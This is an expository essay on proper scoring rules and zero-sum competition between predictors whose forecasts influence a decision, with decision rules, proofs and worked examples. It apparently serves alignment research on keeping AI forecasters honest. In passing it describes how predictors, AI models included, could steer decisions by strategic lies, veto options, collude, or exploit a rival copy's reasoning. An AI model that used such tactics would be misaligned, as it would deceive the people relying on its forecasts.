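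The objection about later ratings also holds in part. Suppose a director is choosing between two reorganisation plans and will rate the result a year later on a scale from 0 to 1. She would rate plan B at 0.8, now or later. She would rate plan A at 0.3 now, but it would leave her dependent on people who would make her rate it at 0.9 later. She pays the predictor by the share scheme above, with her later rating as the utility. If the predictor describes both plans honestly, she picks B and its expected payment is 0.64. If it invents a forecast for plan A that she values at 0.9, she picks A and its expected payment is 0.81. A zero-sum score depends on which outcome occurred and not on how she rates it, so a predictor gains nothing from steering her to plan A. She still needs an accurate record of the outcome. If the rating is something hard to corrupt, such as survival or audited profit, Hudson's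 objection is much weaker, and Oesterheld's scheme has the advantage of working when the predictors disagree.

After talking to Johannes Treutlein, who worked with Hudson on the early version of the zero-sum method, Oesterheld conceded that the method has one clear advantage over his own. His works only for a decision maker who maximises expected utility, whereas zero-sum scoring works for any consistent ranking of forecasts. For example, a hospital might refuse any treatment with more than a 5% risk of death and pick the one with the best average result among the rest. A payment proportional to the utility of the outcome can't express that rule, because a single death doesn't show whether the risk was 4% or 6%. Under zero-sum scoring, the hospital applies its rule to the forecasts. Oesterheld doesn't think this matters much, since he finds maximising expected utility far more plausible than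 the alternatives.

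## Scoring two predictors against each other

A zero-sum score leaves the decision maker's values out of the payment. She picks any symmetric, strictly proper score and applies it to every predictor's forecast for the option she took. She then pays each predictor its own score minus the average of its rivals' scores. If $s(p,q)$ is the expected score of a forecast $p$ when the true distribution is $q$, and she takes option $a$, then predictor $i$ expects

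$$S_i \;=\; s(p_{i,a},q_a)\;-\;\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(p_{j,a},q_a),$$

where $n$ is the number of predictors. With two predictors this is just the difference between their scores, and whatever one gains the other loses.

Subtracting the rival's score removes a predictor's incentive to steer the decision maker. An honest predictor expects a Brier score of $-q(1-q)$, which is why a lone predictor prefers predictable options. With two predictors, that term appears in both scores and cancels. If they report $r_1$ and $r_2$, the first expects $(r_2-q)^2-(r_1-q)^2$, which depends only on their errors. The term for an honest forecast's expected score cancels in the same way under any strictly proper score. A forecast's shortfall is the amount by which its expected score falls below an honest forecast's. It is zero for the truth and positive for everything else. A predictor's expected zero-sum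 score is its rivals' average shortfall minus its own.

Kilgour and Gerchak published a version of this formula in 2004. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) describes their "competitive scoring rule", which takes each player's score and subtracts the average over all $n$ players, including that player. The result is the same formula multiplied by $(n-1)/n$. Kilgour and Gerchak wanted a self-financing forecasting contest, and their forecasters had no decision to influence. Hudson later applied the idea to forecasts that determine a choice and added a decision rule.

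Under that rule, called the optimistic-max rule, the decision maker keeps only the most favourable forecast anyone gave for each option, then takes the option whose remaining forecast she likes best. Hudson used the names "zero-sum" and "optimistic-max" in the preprint of December 2024. In the published paper of 2025, the score became "LSS" (linearly zero-sum, strictly proper and symmetric) and the rule became "ISA-max", where ISA stands for "independent from suboptimal alternatives". The theorem numbers below follow the published paper.

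### One round

In the example with true success probabilities of 0.5 for option 1 and 0.25 for option 2, suppose the decision maker uses the logarithmic score. She announces the score and the rule. Predictors A and B then report at the same time, so neither sees the other's forecasts. A reports the truth, while B reports 0.3 for option 1 and 0.25 for option 2. The decision maker keeps A's 0.5 for option 1 and has 0.25 from both predictors for option 2, so she takes option 1.

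Suppose A gives an option a 50% chance of success and B gives it 30%. If it succeeds, A's logarithmic score is −0.693 and B's is −1.204, so A gains 0.511 and B loses 0.511. If it fails, B's forecast was better and A loses 0.336. Each outcome happens half the time, so A gains 0.087 on average.

Suppose B tells the lie that gained a lone predictor 0.131 and reports 0.2 for option 1. The decision maker still has A's forecast of 0.5, so she still takes option 1, and B expects to lose 0.223. Likewise, if a predictor in the hospital example falsely forecasts 95% mortality with extra care, the hospital relies on the rival's forecast of 20% and gives the care anyway. The lying predictor then expects to lose 0.56 under the Brier score.

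If A and B both falsely report 0.2 for option 1, she takes option 2. Both are honest about option 2, so each scores zero. But this is not an equilibrium, because either predictor could report 0.5 for option 1 instead. She would then take option 1, and the predictor that switched would gain 0.223 from the other's false forecast.

### Why every equilibrium score is zero

In any equilibrium, every predictor's expected score is zero (Lemma 1), and the general result builds on this. A predictor that tells the truth about every option has no shortfall, whichever option the decision maker takes, so its expected score can't be negative. No predictor can have a negative expected score in equilibrium, because it would do better by switching to the truth. Since the scores add up to zero, no predictor can have a positive expected score either.

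The proof needs nothing from the decision rule, but it does need every predictor to know the true probabilities.

(The published definition also lets the decision maker add any amount that depends only on the rivals' forecasts, whereas the preprint allowed only a constant. Neither addition changes what a predictor should report, since it can't affect the amount. Human experts would presumably want a flat fee of this kind, as otherwise they expect to earn nothing. Lemma 1 and the proofs below leave the extra amount out.)

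By the lemma, a set of reports is not an equilibrium if any predictor could get a positive expected score by changing its own report.

### No option oversold, and the best not undersold

Hudson's main result, Theorem 2, applies to two or more predictors with a zero-sum score and the optimistic-max rule. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the truly best option and every predictor reports the truth about it. Universal honesty is one such equilibrium. When a predictor's rivals are all honest, they have no shortfall, so it can't score above zero whatever it reports.

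The proof first shows that, in equilibrium, neither predictor gives any option a forecast better than the truth about the best option. Suppose one does. The decision maker takes the option with the most attractive forecast, and that forecast must be false because no option is that good. Let A be the predictor that gave it. B can report the truth about the same option without changing her choice, since she goes by A's forecast and ignores B's less favourable one. B then has no shortfall and A has some, so B's score is positive. By the lemma, the reports were not an equilibrium.

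In the example, suppose both predictors report 0.6 for option 2. She takes it, and each scores zero. If B instead reports the true probability, 0.25, she still takes option 2 because A reported 0.6, and B gains 0.253.

It remains to show that nobody undersells the best option. Suppose A does. B can report the truth about it, and since no forecast for any option beats that truth, the decision maker takes the best option. A's forecast for it is false and B's isn't, so B's score is again positive. The switch from 0.2 to 0.5 above is an instance. (With more than two predictors both steps still work, because one false forecast among the rivals is enough to make their average shortfall positive.)

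Together, the two steps rule out every forecast for the best option that is more or less attractive than the truth, but not false forecasts that are equally attractive. Hudson excludes these by assuming that the decision maker has some way of breaking ties, so that no two different forecasts are equally attractive to her. The result doesn't seem to depend much on this assumption, because if A gives the best option a false forecast exactly as attractive as the true one, the decision maker still takes that option, and an honest B outscores A in expectation.

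Scoring two predictors against each other can penalise an inaccurate forecast that would go unpenalised with only one predictor. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, no proper payment could penalise a lone predictor for forecasting 25% recovery, 50% disability and 25% death when the true probabilities were 40%, 20% and 40%. Against an honest rival, the same forecast loses 0.193 on average under the logarithmic score.

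The decision maker's use of the more optimistic forecast for each option also matters. If they used the more pessimistic one, they would still rely on A's false 0.2 for option 1 even after B told the truth. To get option 1 chosen and gain from A's error, B would have to lie about option 2.

### Forecasts for the options not taken

Theorem 2 settles the forecast for only one option. For the others, honesty is never worse than lying, but some lies cost nothing.

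In the example, both predictors report 0.5 for option 1 and the decision maker takes it. Suppose A reports $x$ for option 2, whose true probability is 0.25. Could B profit from the error? Only if she takes option 2, and for that B has to give it a forecast slightly above 0.5. This is itself an overstatement, so B profits only if A's forecast is even worse than that. A's report is safe as long as

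$$s(x,\,0.25)\;\ge\; s(0.5,\,0.25).$$

Under the logarithmic score, the right-hand side is −0.693, and the left-hand side exceeds this for any $x$ between about 0.08 and 0.5. Any pair of reports in that range can be part of an equilibrium. If A reported 0.05, though, B could get option 2 chosen by reporting just over 0.5, and would expect to gain about 0.09.

The range narrows as option 2 gets closer to being the best:

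| True probability for option 2 | Reports that survive, logarithmic score | Reports that survive, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.001 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.50 |

A decision maker can therefore trust the forecast for a close runner-up to within a few points, but she can learn little from the forecast for a bad option except that it is not the best. How far off that forecast can be depends partly on the score. Under the Brier score, a predictor can report that a poor option has no chance, but under the logarithmic score, reporting zero for something that could happen creates an infinite shortfall, which a rival would always exploit.

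The bounds are tighter when one of the outcomes being forecast is very good. Suppose success is worth 1 to the decision maker and there is also a jackpot worth 100, which neither option can produce. B can now make option 2 look better than option 1 by adding a 0.25% chance of the jackpot to its forecast, instead of doubling option 2's success probability. This lowers B's score by only about 0.0025. A forecast for option 2 that leaves out the jackpot is now safe only if its success probability is between about 0.22 and 0.28.

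So neither predictor gains from lying about an option not taken, and a large lie risks a loss. Hudson and Treutlein thought this might be enough for predictors to settle on honest forecasts for every option. They may be right, but Theorem 2 doesn't imply it. Hudson also gives a decision rule that strictly rewards honesty about every option, though it is fragile in other ways.

### Whether another score could work

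Two predictors and an optimistic decision maker don't ensure honest reports unless each predictor's score is reduced by the other's. Suppose she gives each predictor its logarithmic score without this subtraction. If both report 0.2 for option 1, she takes option 2, and each has an expected score of −0.562. If one predictor switches to the true probability for option 1, she takes option 1 and that predictor's expected score falls to −0.693, so neither will switch. Honest reporting is also an equilibrium, but both predictors have higher expected scores in the dishonest one.

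According to Hudson's uniqueness theorem (Theorem 5), only a zero-sum score can avoid this kind of problem, provided the score is symmetric. The theorem's exact claim has changed between versions. In the preprint, where it is Theorem 6, Hudson states that if a symmetric score and a decision rule are together quasi-strictly proper, the score must be zero-sum. That claim is too strong because the preprint's definition of quasi-strictly proper mostly concerns equilibrium, so one could change a zero-sum score for combinations of reports that never occur in equilibrium and keep the property. Hudson acknowledged this in an informal account and added the condition that the score must strictly reward honesty about whichever option the decision maker takes.

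In the published paper, Hudson builds that condition into the definition and makes two further changes to the theorem. It now allows the added amount to depend on the rivals' forecasts, which the preprint's formula wrongly excluded. It also requires that the score can work, with a suitable decision rule, "for any set of complete and transitive principal's preferences", where "any" presumably means "every". Chen and Kash's decision maker who takes the most predictable option could use an ordinary Brier score for each predictor, even though that score is not zero-sum, because the predictors already want what she wants. The claim is more plausible if the same score must also work for a decision maker with the opposite preferences.

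Oesterheld's scheme, in which one predictor recommends and another forecasts, has no zero-sum element, but it is not a counterexample because it is not symmetric in Hudson's sense. Hudson's definition requires symmetry across both predictors and outcomes. The scheme has neither, because it rewards the first predictor by utility and the second by a different formula.

Boeken and colleagues describe another method that falls outside the theorem and uses only one predictor. The predictor's reward is the decision maker's utility plus a suitably scaled strictly proper score. If the scale is small enough, the reward for accuracy can't outweigh the difference in utility between two options, so the predictor has no reason to steer her to the worse one. With three or more outcomes, at least, the scale must depend on how close the options can be in utility, because a single scale that worked for every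 set of options would contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's result.

Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, and that developers will have to build in a zero-sum score on purpose. That seems right for scores that ignore which outcomes are good. It doesn't follow for scores in general, because a developer willing to reward good outcomes could use the other methods instead.

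### When the predictors know different things

Everything so far assumes that all predictors know the true probabilities. The cancellation depends on this assumption, because a more predictable option raises both scores equally only if both predictors can predict it equally well.

Suppose B knows nothing and always reports 0.5. B's expected logarithmic score is then −0.693 for every option, so subtracting it from A's score does not change A's incentives. A knows the truth and expects a score, after the subtraction, of 0.131 if the decision maker takes option 2 and 0 if she takes option 1. The difference of 0.131 is the same amount a lone predictor gained by lying.

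Whether A can gain the 0.131 depends on the decision rule. If the decision maker averages the two forecasts for each option, A can gain it by reporting 0.2 for option 1. The average for option 1 is then 0.35, against 0.375 for option 2, so she takes option 2. Under the optimistic-max rule, she uses B's 0.5 for both options, so they tie. A can break the tie in favour of option 2 by reporting slightly more than 0.5 for it, but that forecast is no better than B's, so A gains nothing. Under this rule, A gains the 0.131 only if the decision maker breaks ties in favour of option 2.

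The optimistic rule does worse against other kinds of ignorance. Suppose B is right about option 1 but wrongly believes that option 2 has a 1% chance of success. A can report just over 50% for option 2, have it taken, and expect to gain 0.47 because B's error is much larger. The same threat kept forecasts within bounds in the last table, but here B doesn't know enough to avoid it, so A can use it to mislead the decision maker. In Hudson and Treutlein's example, one of two film recommenders always predicts the lowest possible rating for *Pulp Fiction*, so the other can gain by getting people to watch it.

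If B errs in the other direction, A can gain from the error without lying. Suppose B sincerely reports 0.6 for option 2. The decision maker believes B and takes option 2, and A gains 0.253 by reporting honestly. A could prevent the mistake only by reporting more than 0.6 for option 1, and would then lose about 0.02 instead.

If B is right about option 1 and reports anything between about 0.08 and 0.5 for option 2, A can't gain by getting option 2 taken. So small differences between predictors need not do harm, as long as the options are not too close and neither predictor overrates a bad one enough to put it first.

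Honesty can fail even if neither predictor knows more than the other, when each has different private information. Suppose both know that option 1 succeeds half the time. Each also gets a private tip about option 2, which is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the other's tip. Option 2 succeeds with probability 0.9 if both tips are good, 0.4 if only one is, and 0.1 if neither is. A predictor with a good tip therefore believes option 2 will succeed with probability 0.65, and one with a bad tip believes the probability is 0.25.

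Suppose B reports what it believes, and A has a bad tip. The decision maker takes option 2, and so scores A's forecast for it, only if B has a good tip. The true probability in that case is 0.4, so A does better to report 0.4 than the 0.25 it believes. Even if both predictors report honestly, the decision maker can choose badly. If just one of the tips is good, she goes by the report of 0.65 and takes option 2, although the two tips together make it the worse option.

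Hudson sees predictors' private information as the main difficulty. A predictor does best by reporting, for each option, what it would believe if it learned that the decision maker had chosen that option. This differs from its current belief because her choice reveals something about what the other predictors reported. Hudson spent a good part of the project looking for a score and a decision rule that would make predictors with private information honest, and came to doubt that any exist.

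A predictor that can influence events can create its own private information. If it bribed an election candidate to withdraw, it would know something its rival didn't, and could score higher because of it. The zero-sum score gives such a predictor no reason to make the world more or less predictable for everyone, but it does give it a reason to make the world less predictable for its rival.

Disagreement also lets predictors gain by colluding when there are more than two of them. Chun and Shachter show that under zero-sum scoring, any group whose members disagree can gain by coordinating their reports, as long as the group excludes at least one predictor. This holds for the common scores, including the Brier score. Suppose there are three predictors, and two of them believe the probability of an event is 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. If those two report honestly, their Brier scores add up to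 −0.68 whether or not the event happens. If both report 0.5, the total is −0.50. After the subtraction, their combined score is 0.09 higher and the third predictor's is 0.09 lower, and the decision maker doesn't learn that the two disagreed. This is a good reason to use only two predictors, since there is then no third to exploit.

An AI developer, unlike someone hiring human experts, can use two copies of one model. The copies would have the same beliefs, so the assumption would hold more or less automatically. Hudson points out that this introduces another assumption, about how the copies reason. If a copy treats its twin's report as fixed, it faces the incentives described above. If it reasons that its twin will report whatever it does, it expects a score of zero from any report, true or false, and has no incentive to be honest. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model reasons in the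 first way and continues to do so.

Hudson also suggests that separate models of similar ability may end up with similar beliefs. It would then be hard to guess where the other model is weaker, so manipulation might not be worth the risk. Hudson doesn't consider this a solution and doesn't expect it to hold for very powerful models. Hudson also conjectures, but hasn't proved, that predictors who start from the same prior beliefs and report publicly over repeated rounds would converge on what they would believe if they pooled their information. The obstacle is that a predictor might lie in an early round to mislead its rival and profit from the rival's mistakes later.

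No later work seems to have settled the question. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (July 2026) claims that zero-sum competition removes the incentive to influence the decision, but only under the original paper's conditions. The closest recent result, in Babichenko's *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026), concerns a different contest, in which a government repeatedly picks one of several policies and an opposition names the policy it would have picked. The public sees only how the government's choices turn out. One side knows everything the other knows and more, and each cares only about being judged the better informed.

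If both sides choose at the same time, a scoring test can identify the better-informed side in the long run. But with two policies to choose from, no such test can guarantee the public more than half of what the best decisions would bring, and the public could get half by tossing a coin. Babichenko notes that tests comparing two forecasters usually encourage accurate forecasts, but that they lose this property when the contestants choose actions and nobody sees what the rejected actions would have led to.

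The result shows that two rivals with unequal information and directly opposed interests can leave the public no better off than chance, even when the test between them works. It doesn't carry over directly to zero-sum scoring, because the contestants name policies without forecasting what those policies would do, and one of the contestants makes the decision.

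## Turning the forecasts into a choice: disagreement and long lists of options

Zero-sum scoring removes a predictor's reason to prefer one option to another, but the decision maker still needs a rule for when two predictors disagree about the same option. Under the optimistic-max rule, she believes the more favourable forecast. A cautious person would probably believe the less favourable one, but that can go badly wrong with the same score.

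Suppose the decision maker keeps the least favourable forecast for each option and then takes the option whose remaining forecast she likes best. Options 1 and 2 succeed with true probabilities 0.5 and 0.25. Predictor A reports that option 1 is certain to fail but gives the true probability for option 2, while predictor B gives the true probability for both. She keeps A's zero for option 1, so she takes option 2. Both predictors gave the same forecast for option 2, so each scores zero. B can't raise its score, because her figure for option 1 stays at zero whatever B reports. If she settles ties in favour of option 2, these reports are an equilibrium in which A blocks the better option without lowering its own score.

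B can still counter a milder lie, such as 0.2 for option 1, but only with a false warning about option 2, for which a report of 0.1 is enough.

A forecaster can also gain by vetoing an option. Suppose B correctly reports 0.5 for option 1 but slightly overrates option 2, at 0.4. If A reports 0.2 for option 1 and the true 0.25 for option 2, the decision maker takes option 2 and A expects to gain 0.05. Under the optimistic rule, she would have taken option 1 because of B's 0.5.

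### A veto in a market of traders

The same veto appears in a part of decision theory unrelated to paying experts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal mathematical language and refines those probabilities over time. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on the statements and the prices serve as the probabilities.

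A decision maker that uses these forecasts to take the option with the highest expected reward can keep choosing a worse option, as Garrabrant pointed out in 2017. Suppose an agent can take either \$5 or \$10, and its reward is a tenth of the amount, so 0.5 or 1. One trader, who holds most of the market's wealth, bets that the reward will be about 0.5 if the agent takes \$5 and about 0 if it takes \$10, so the agent takes \$5. The first bet was accurate and the market cancels the second, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. Other traders know better but don't have enough money to move the price, so the agent can go on taking \$5 forever.

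The rich trader is in the same position as A under the pessimistic rule. Its forecast for the better option determines the price and also prevents anyone from testing that forecast.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the problem by replacing the market price with an auction. The agent faces a long series of decisions and has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its reward. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more money than it has, so one that keeps overestimating rewards runs out. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's cumulative allowance grows without limit, so the agent never stops testing a hypothesis that keeps predicting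 more reward than the agent expects.

With \$5 and \$10 on offer, a hypothesis that recommends \$10 and promises a reward of 1 breaks even every time it wins. A hypothesis that favours \$5 cannot bid against \$10. It can win only by promising at least as much for \$5, and then it loses half a unit each time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always guarantees a certain reward, and the agent can easily tell which option that is, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least that much.

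The auction and the optimistic-max rule both test the highest promise. Oesterheld has also compared this to a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown odds, which treats a machine as if it were as good as it could plausibly be while its odds are still uncertain. The two differ in what they require. The auction works with hypotheses that are quite different from each other, but it pays them according to the reward, so someone has to measure how good each outcome was. It also gives no guarantee about any single decision.

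Hudson thinks zero-sum scoring could repair the market itself, with minor changes to the definition of a logical inductor. But a result for predictors with the same beliefs may not apply to traders who disagree. One suggestion is to give each trader a duplicate and make the trades between the two zero-sum. The two would share the same beliefs, but it isn't obvious that this would stop a richer pair from dominating the price.

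### Averaging two forecasts

A decision maker who dislikes both extremes can average the forecasts for each option and take the option with the best average. Hudson proves (Theorem 3 of the published paper) that this works with a zero-sum score if there are exactly two predictors and her preferences satisfy a condition called Independence. In every equilibrium, she then takes the best option and both predictors report the truth about it, as under the optimistic-max rule.

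Independence says that mixing two forecasts with the same third forecast, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two she prefers. In symbols, for any forecasts $a$, $b$ and $c$ and any weight $w$ above 0 and up to 1,

$$a\succ b \quad\text{exactly when}\quad w\,a+(1-w)\,c\;\succ\;w\,b+(1-w)\,c,$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies it. So does someone who compares options on the risk of death alone and looks at cost only to break ties.

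The hospital that refuses any treatment with more than a 5% risk of death can reverse its preference between two treatments when each is mixed with the same third one. Suppose treatment X kills 6% of patients and cures the rest, while treatment Y kills nobody but fully cures only half, leaving the others partly recovered. The hospital refuses X and chooses Y. Now suppose that under either option, a random half of the patients get treatment Z instead, after which everyone partly recovers. The mixture with X carries only a 3% risk of death, so the hospital allows it and prefers it to the mixture with Y because it cures more patients. Hudson's proof for averaging doesn't cover such a hospital, but the proof for the optimistic rule does.

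A short argument shows where the condition comes in. Suppose A's forecast for the best option is $x$, which is worse than the truth $q^*$, and A rates no other option above $q^*$. B can report $q^*$ for the best option and copy $x$ onto all the others. If A's forecast for one of those others is $z$, the decision maker compares

$$\tfrac12x+\tfrac12q^*\qquad\text{with}\qquad\tfrac12z+\tfrac12x.$$

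Both give $x$ the same weight, so by Independence she ranks them as she would rank $q^*$ and $z$. She takes the best option, and B gains because A's forecast for it is false. If A instead rates some option above $q^*$, B can report the true distribution of A's top-rated option as its forecast for every option on the list. The averages then differ only in A's forecasts, so she takes A's top-rated option, for which A's forecast is false and B's is true. In both cases B expects a positive score, which can't happen in equilibrium.

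Suppose the options succeed with probabilities 0.95 and 0.90, and A reports 0.01 and 0.90. If B reports the true probabilities, the averages are 0.48 and 0.90, and the decision maker takes option 2. If B instead reports 0.95 and 0.01, the averages are 0.48 and 0.455, she takes option 1, and B gains 0.88 under the Brier score. So under averaging B has to lie about option 2 to expose A's lie about option 1, while under the optimistic rule a truthful report would have been enough.

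The argument also depends on the two predictors counting equally. Suppose A has a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1, and the options again have probabilities 0.5 and 0.25. If A reports 0 for option 1 and 0.25 for option 2, B can't raise the weighted average for option 1 above 0.1 or lower the one for option 2 below 0.225. A again has a veto, like Garrabrant's rich trader. A decision maker who learns over time that A is usually the better forecaster will be tempted to use such weights.

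### Three or more predictors

Averaging can fail even with equal weights once there are three predictors. If the true probabilities are again 0.95 and 0.90, and all three predictors report 0.01 and 0.90, the decision maker takes option 2. All three are right about it, so each scores zero. Even if B makes the strongest possible reports in favor of option 1, 1 for it and 0 for option 2, the averages are 0.34 and 0.60, and she still takes option 2. No predictor can gain by changing its report alone, so this is an equilibrium, and she never finds out that option 1 was better.

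She loses only five percentage points here, but the loss can be much larger. With three predictors, the same trap works even if option 2 succeeds only 52% of the time. With eleven, it works even at 12%, because each predictor has less influence on the averages. If ten of them report 0.01 for option 1 and 0.12 for option 2, the eleventh can't raise option 1's average above option 2's, so she chooses option 2 and gives up a 95% chance of success for a 12% one.

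Two of the three predictors can escape by acting together. If B and C both report 0.95 for option 1 and 0.40 for option 2, the averages become 0.64 and 0.57. She takes option 1, B and C each gain 0.44 under the Brier score, and A loses 0.88. The preprint of Hudson's paper turns this into a theorem (Theorem 4). With a zero-sum score, averaging and Independence, any number of predictors is enough if we count only sets of reports from which no group can gain by deviating together. Honest reporting by all predictors meets this stricter condition.

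Coalitions are awkward for the decision maker to rely on, because predictors who disagree can also use them to hide their disagreement from her, as Chun and Shachter's result shows. Coalitions help her only as long as all the predictors have the same beliefs.

She can also escape the trap without coalitions by picking one predictor at random and acting only on that predictor's forecasts. Suppose B tells the truth while its two rivals both report 0.01 for option 1 and 0.90 for option 2. With probability one third she picks B and takes option 1, and B gains 0.88. Otherwise she takes option 2, where B gains nothing because everyone's forecast is right. B's expected gain from telling the truth is 0.29, so the bad equilibrium no longer exists.

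Hudson proves (Theorem 10) that this rule works for two or more predictors without assuming Independence. If the decision maker listens to a predictor who is truthful about every option, she takes the best one, and any rival who misreported it loses. So in equilibrium every predictor reports the best option correctly. A predictor who still favoured another option must be overstating it, and would lose to an honest rival whenever the decision maker followed its advice. In equilibrium they therefore all favour the best option, and it makes no difference which predictor she follows.

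Theorem 11 of the preprint, which the published paper leaves out, offers a compromise. The decision maker normally averages all the forecasts, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ she leaves out one predictor chosen at random. This works with two predictors, because leaving one out means listening to the other alone, but it doesn't seem to work with three. In the example with 0.95 and 0.90, when C is left out, B can get option 1 taken only if B has reported less than 0.11 for option 2. Most of the time, though, the decision maker leaves nobody out, takes option 2, and scores B's very inaccurate forecast for it. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, B loses about 0.58 on average from those cases and gains at most 0.06 from the others. The decision maker could solve this by listening to one predictor alone with probability $\epsilon$ instead of leaving one out, because B could then expose the others by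 telling the truth about both options.

### Seeking out disagreement

All these rules leave some room for false forecasts about the options the decision maker doesn't take, but Hudson has one rule that leaves none. If the predictors' forecasts differ on any option, she takes an option on which they differ. If they agree on every option, she takes the one with the best forecast.

With this rule and a zero-sum score, universal honesty is the only equilibrium (Theorem 4 of the published paper). If a rival of B misreports any option and B reports all of them truthfully, at least one option is disputed, so the decision maker takes a disputed option. B is right about that option and somebody else is wrong, so B's expected score is positive. This rules out even small errors. For example, if both predictors report 0.30 for an option that succeeds 25% of the time, either of them can correct the figure,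 have the option taken, and gain an expected 0.006 under the logarithmic score. Under the optimistic rule, neither could have gained by correcting it.

In equilibrium the predictors agree about every option, so she never takes a disputed one. But this requires them to agree exactly. If one reports 0.2500 for a poor option and the other reports 0.2501, and they agree about the rest, she takes the poor option under the rule. If every forecast is slightly noisy, every option is in dispute and the rule does not narrow her choice, so she might take the best option or the most dangerous one.

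She could ignore differences below some margin. But under the Brier score, the predictors could then misreport an option by up to half the margin without a rival being able to gain from it. She would also need a margin wider than any difference between their honest forecasts.

Forecast errors do much less harm under the optimistic and averaging rules. If every forecast is within one percentage point of the truth, either rule leads to an option whose chance of success is at most two points below the best. Hudson claims this kind of stability only for reasonable preferences. The restriction matters because if the decision maker values one possible outcome at 100 times an ordinary success, an error of one point in its probability changes an option's expected value by as much as a certain success is worth.

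### Keeping to the rule

Suppose a hospital is choosing between a new treatment and the standard one, and the predictors disagree sharply. A forecasts that the new treatment works 60% of the time and the standard one 50%. B forecasts 10% for the new treatment and 45% for the standard one.

| Rule | Figures for new and standard treatment | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.60 and 0.50 | New |
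| Pessimistic | 0.10 and 0.45 | Standard |
| Averaging | 0.35 and 0.475 | Standard |
| Random predictor | A's or B's, by coin toss | New or standard |
| Disagreement-seeking | None | Either, since both are in dispute |

Under the optimistic rule, the hospital would give patients the new treatment even though one of its two advisers says it fails nine times in ten. If the hospital instead tossed a coin to choose which adviser to follow, it would give the new treatment half of the time. Hudson doubts that a decision maker would follow either rule, since both require ignoring half of the advice.

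How she would respond to the disagreement in this table matters even though the predictors agree about the best option in equilibrium, because that equilibrium depends on what they expect her to do if they disagree. If they expect her to reject any option with a sufficiently alarming forecast, then one such forecast works as a veto, and she is using the pessimistic rule whatever she announced. Hudson and Treutlein note that in some applications software could make the choice, which would remove the doubt about whether she will follow her announced rule.

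The decision maker also has a good reason not to follow the optimistic rule. When two predictors disagree about an option, at least one of them doesn't know the true probabilities, so the assumption behind all these theorems has failed and none of them justifies believing the optimist. She would most likely average the forecasts anyway, and for two predictors with equal weights, averaging has nearly the same guarantee. Averaging is therefore more practical for anyone who maximises expected utility. For a decision maker with a hard limit on some risk, the optimistic rule is the one with a proof, but she has to be committed to following it.

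### Options that leave out details

So far the list of options has been short and complete. In practice people describe their options loosely, and a forecast can then influence whatever the description leaves open. Hudson's example is a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. A forecast that she won't enjoy a restaurant may lead her to order something cheap there, which she then doesn't enjoy.

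Suppose a diner orders the house speciality if the forecast gives her an 80% chance of enjoying the meal, and the soup if it gives her 10%. She enjoys the speciality 80% of the time and the soup 10% of the time, so either forecast is accurate once she has read it. A lone predictor scored with the Brier score has an expected score of −0.16 if it forecasts 80% and −0.09 if it forecasts 10%, so it in effect recommends the soup by giving an accurate forecast of 10%.

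Two predictors with a zero-sum score have no such preference, since they score zero whether both report 80% or both report 10%. But they have no preference for the better meal either. Whether one of them could gain by moving from 10% to 80% depends on which forecast the diner has in mind when she orders, and a rule for ranking restaurants doesn't determine which one that is. Hudson studied the case in which one predictor reports first, the others see that forecast before giving theirs, and nobody else sees the later forecasts until the outcome is known. If any forecasts come true once published, the predictors all settle on the same one of these, but have no preference among them.

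Describing the options in more detail solves this problem. A forecast for a particular dish at a particular restaurant leaves much less to influence, and one that also specifies the time and the table leaves almost nothing. But more detail makes the list of options longer. Twenty restaurants with thirty dishes each already make 600 options, and a government choosing the details of a policy could easily have millions, which is more forecasts than anyone can read.

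### Searching a long list

Hudson proposes halving the list repeatedly. The decision maker splits it in half and asks each predictor for a separate forecast of what will happen if she goes on to choose from each half. She keeps the half with the better forecast, splits that in two, and asks again, until one option is left. A list of 600 options takes at most 10 comparisons and a list of a million takes at most 20, because the number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the list's length (Theorem 6).

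The forecast for each half of the list is the probability of success if she keeps that half and continues the search, not the average over its options. Suppose four options succeed with probabilities 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and she splits them into the first two and the last two. If she keeps the first pair, she will next compare 0.3 with 0.6 and take the 0.6 option. If she keeps the second pair, she will end up with the 0.5 option. The honest forecasts in the first round are therefore 0.6 and 0.5, so she keeps the first pair and then takes the best of the four options.

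The proof works backwards in the same way. When two options remain, she takes the better one, by the main theorem. The predictors know this one round earlier, so each pair amounts to a single option, the better of the two. The theorem then applies to the choice between the pairs, and so on back to the first round. The result holds however she splits the list. The diner could choose a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish, adding a detail each time. "Italian" is a vague description, but the later rounds fill in the details, and each round has its own forecasts.

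Under zero-sum scoring, a predictor has no incentive to distort an early forecast to reach a later question that suits it better, because every later round has an expected score of zero in equilibrium. The search therefore needs the plain zero-sum score, without the optional extra amount based on the rivals' forecasts. That amount is harmless in a single decision, but in a search an early forecast affects which questions come later, and so what the rivals forecast and how large the extra amount is. Even a flat fee for each round could give predictors a reason to distort their forecasts if one half of the list took more rounds to search than the other.

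The search saves work for the decision maker but not for the predictors. To forecast the result of choosing from half a million options, a predictor has to know which one she would finally take. It therefore has to know her preferences well, even though its reward isn't based on them. Oesterheld has pointed out that if the choice is between chocolate ice cream, strawberry ice cream and mud, a predictor won't spend much time working out what eating mud is like. It only needs to know enough to be sure that its rival can't gain by recommending mud.

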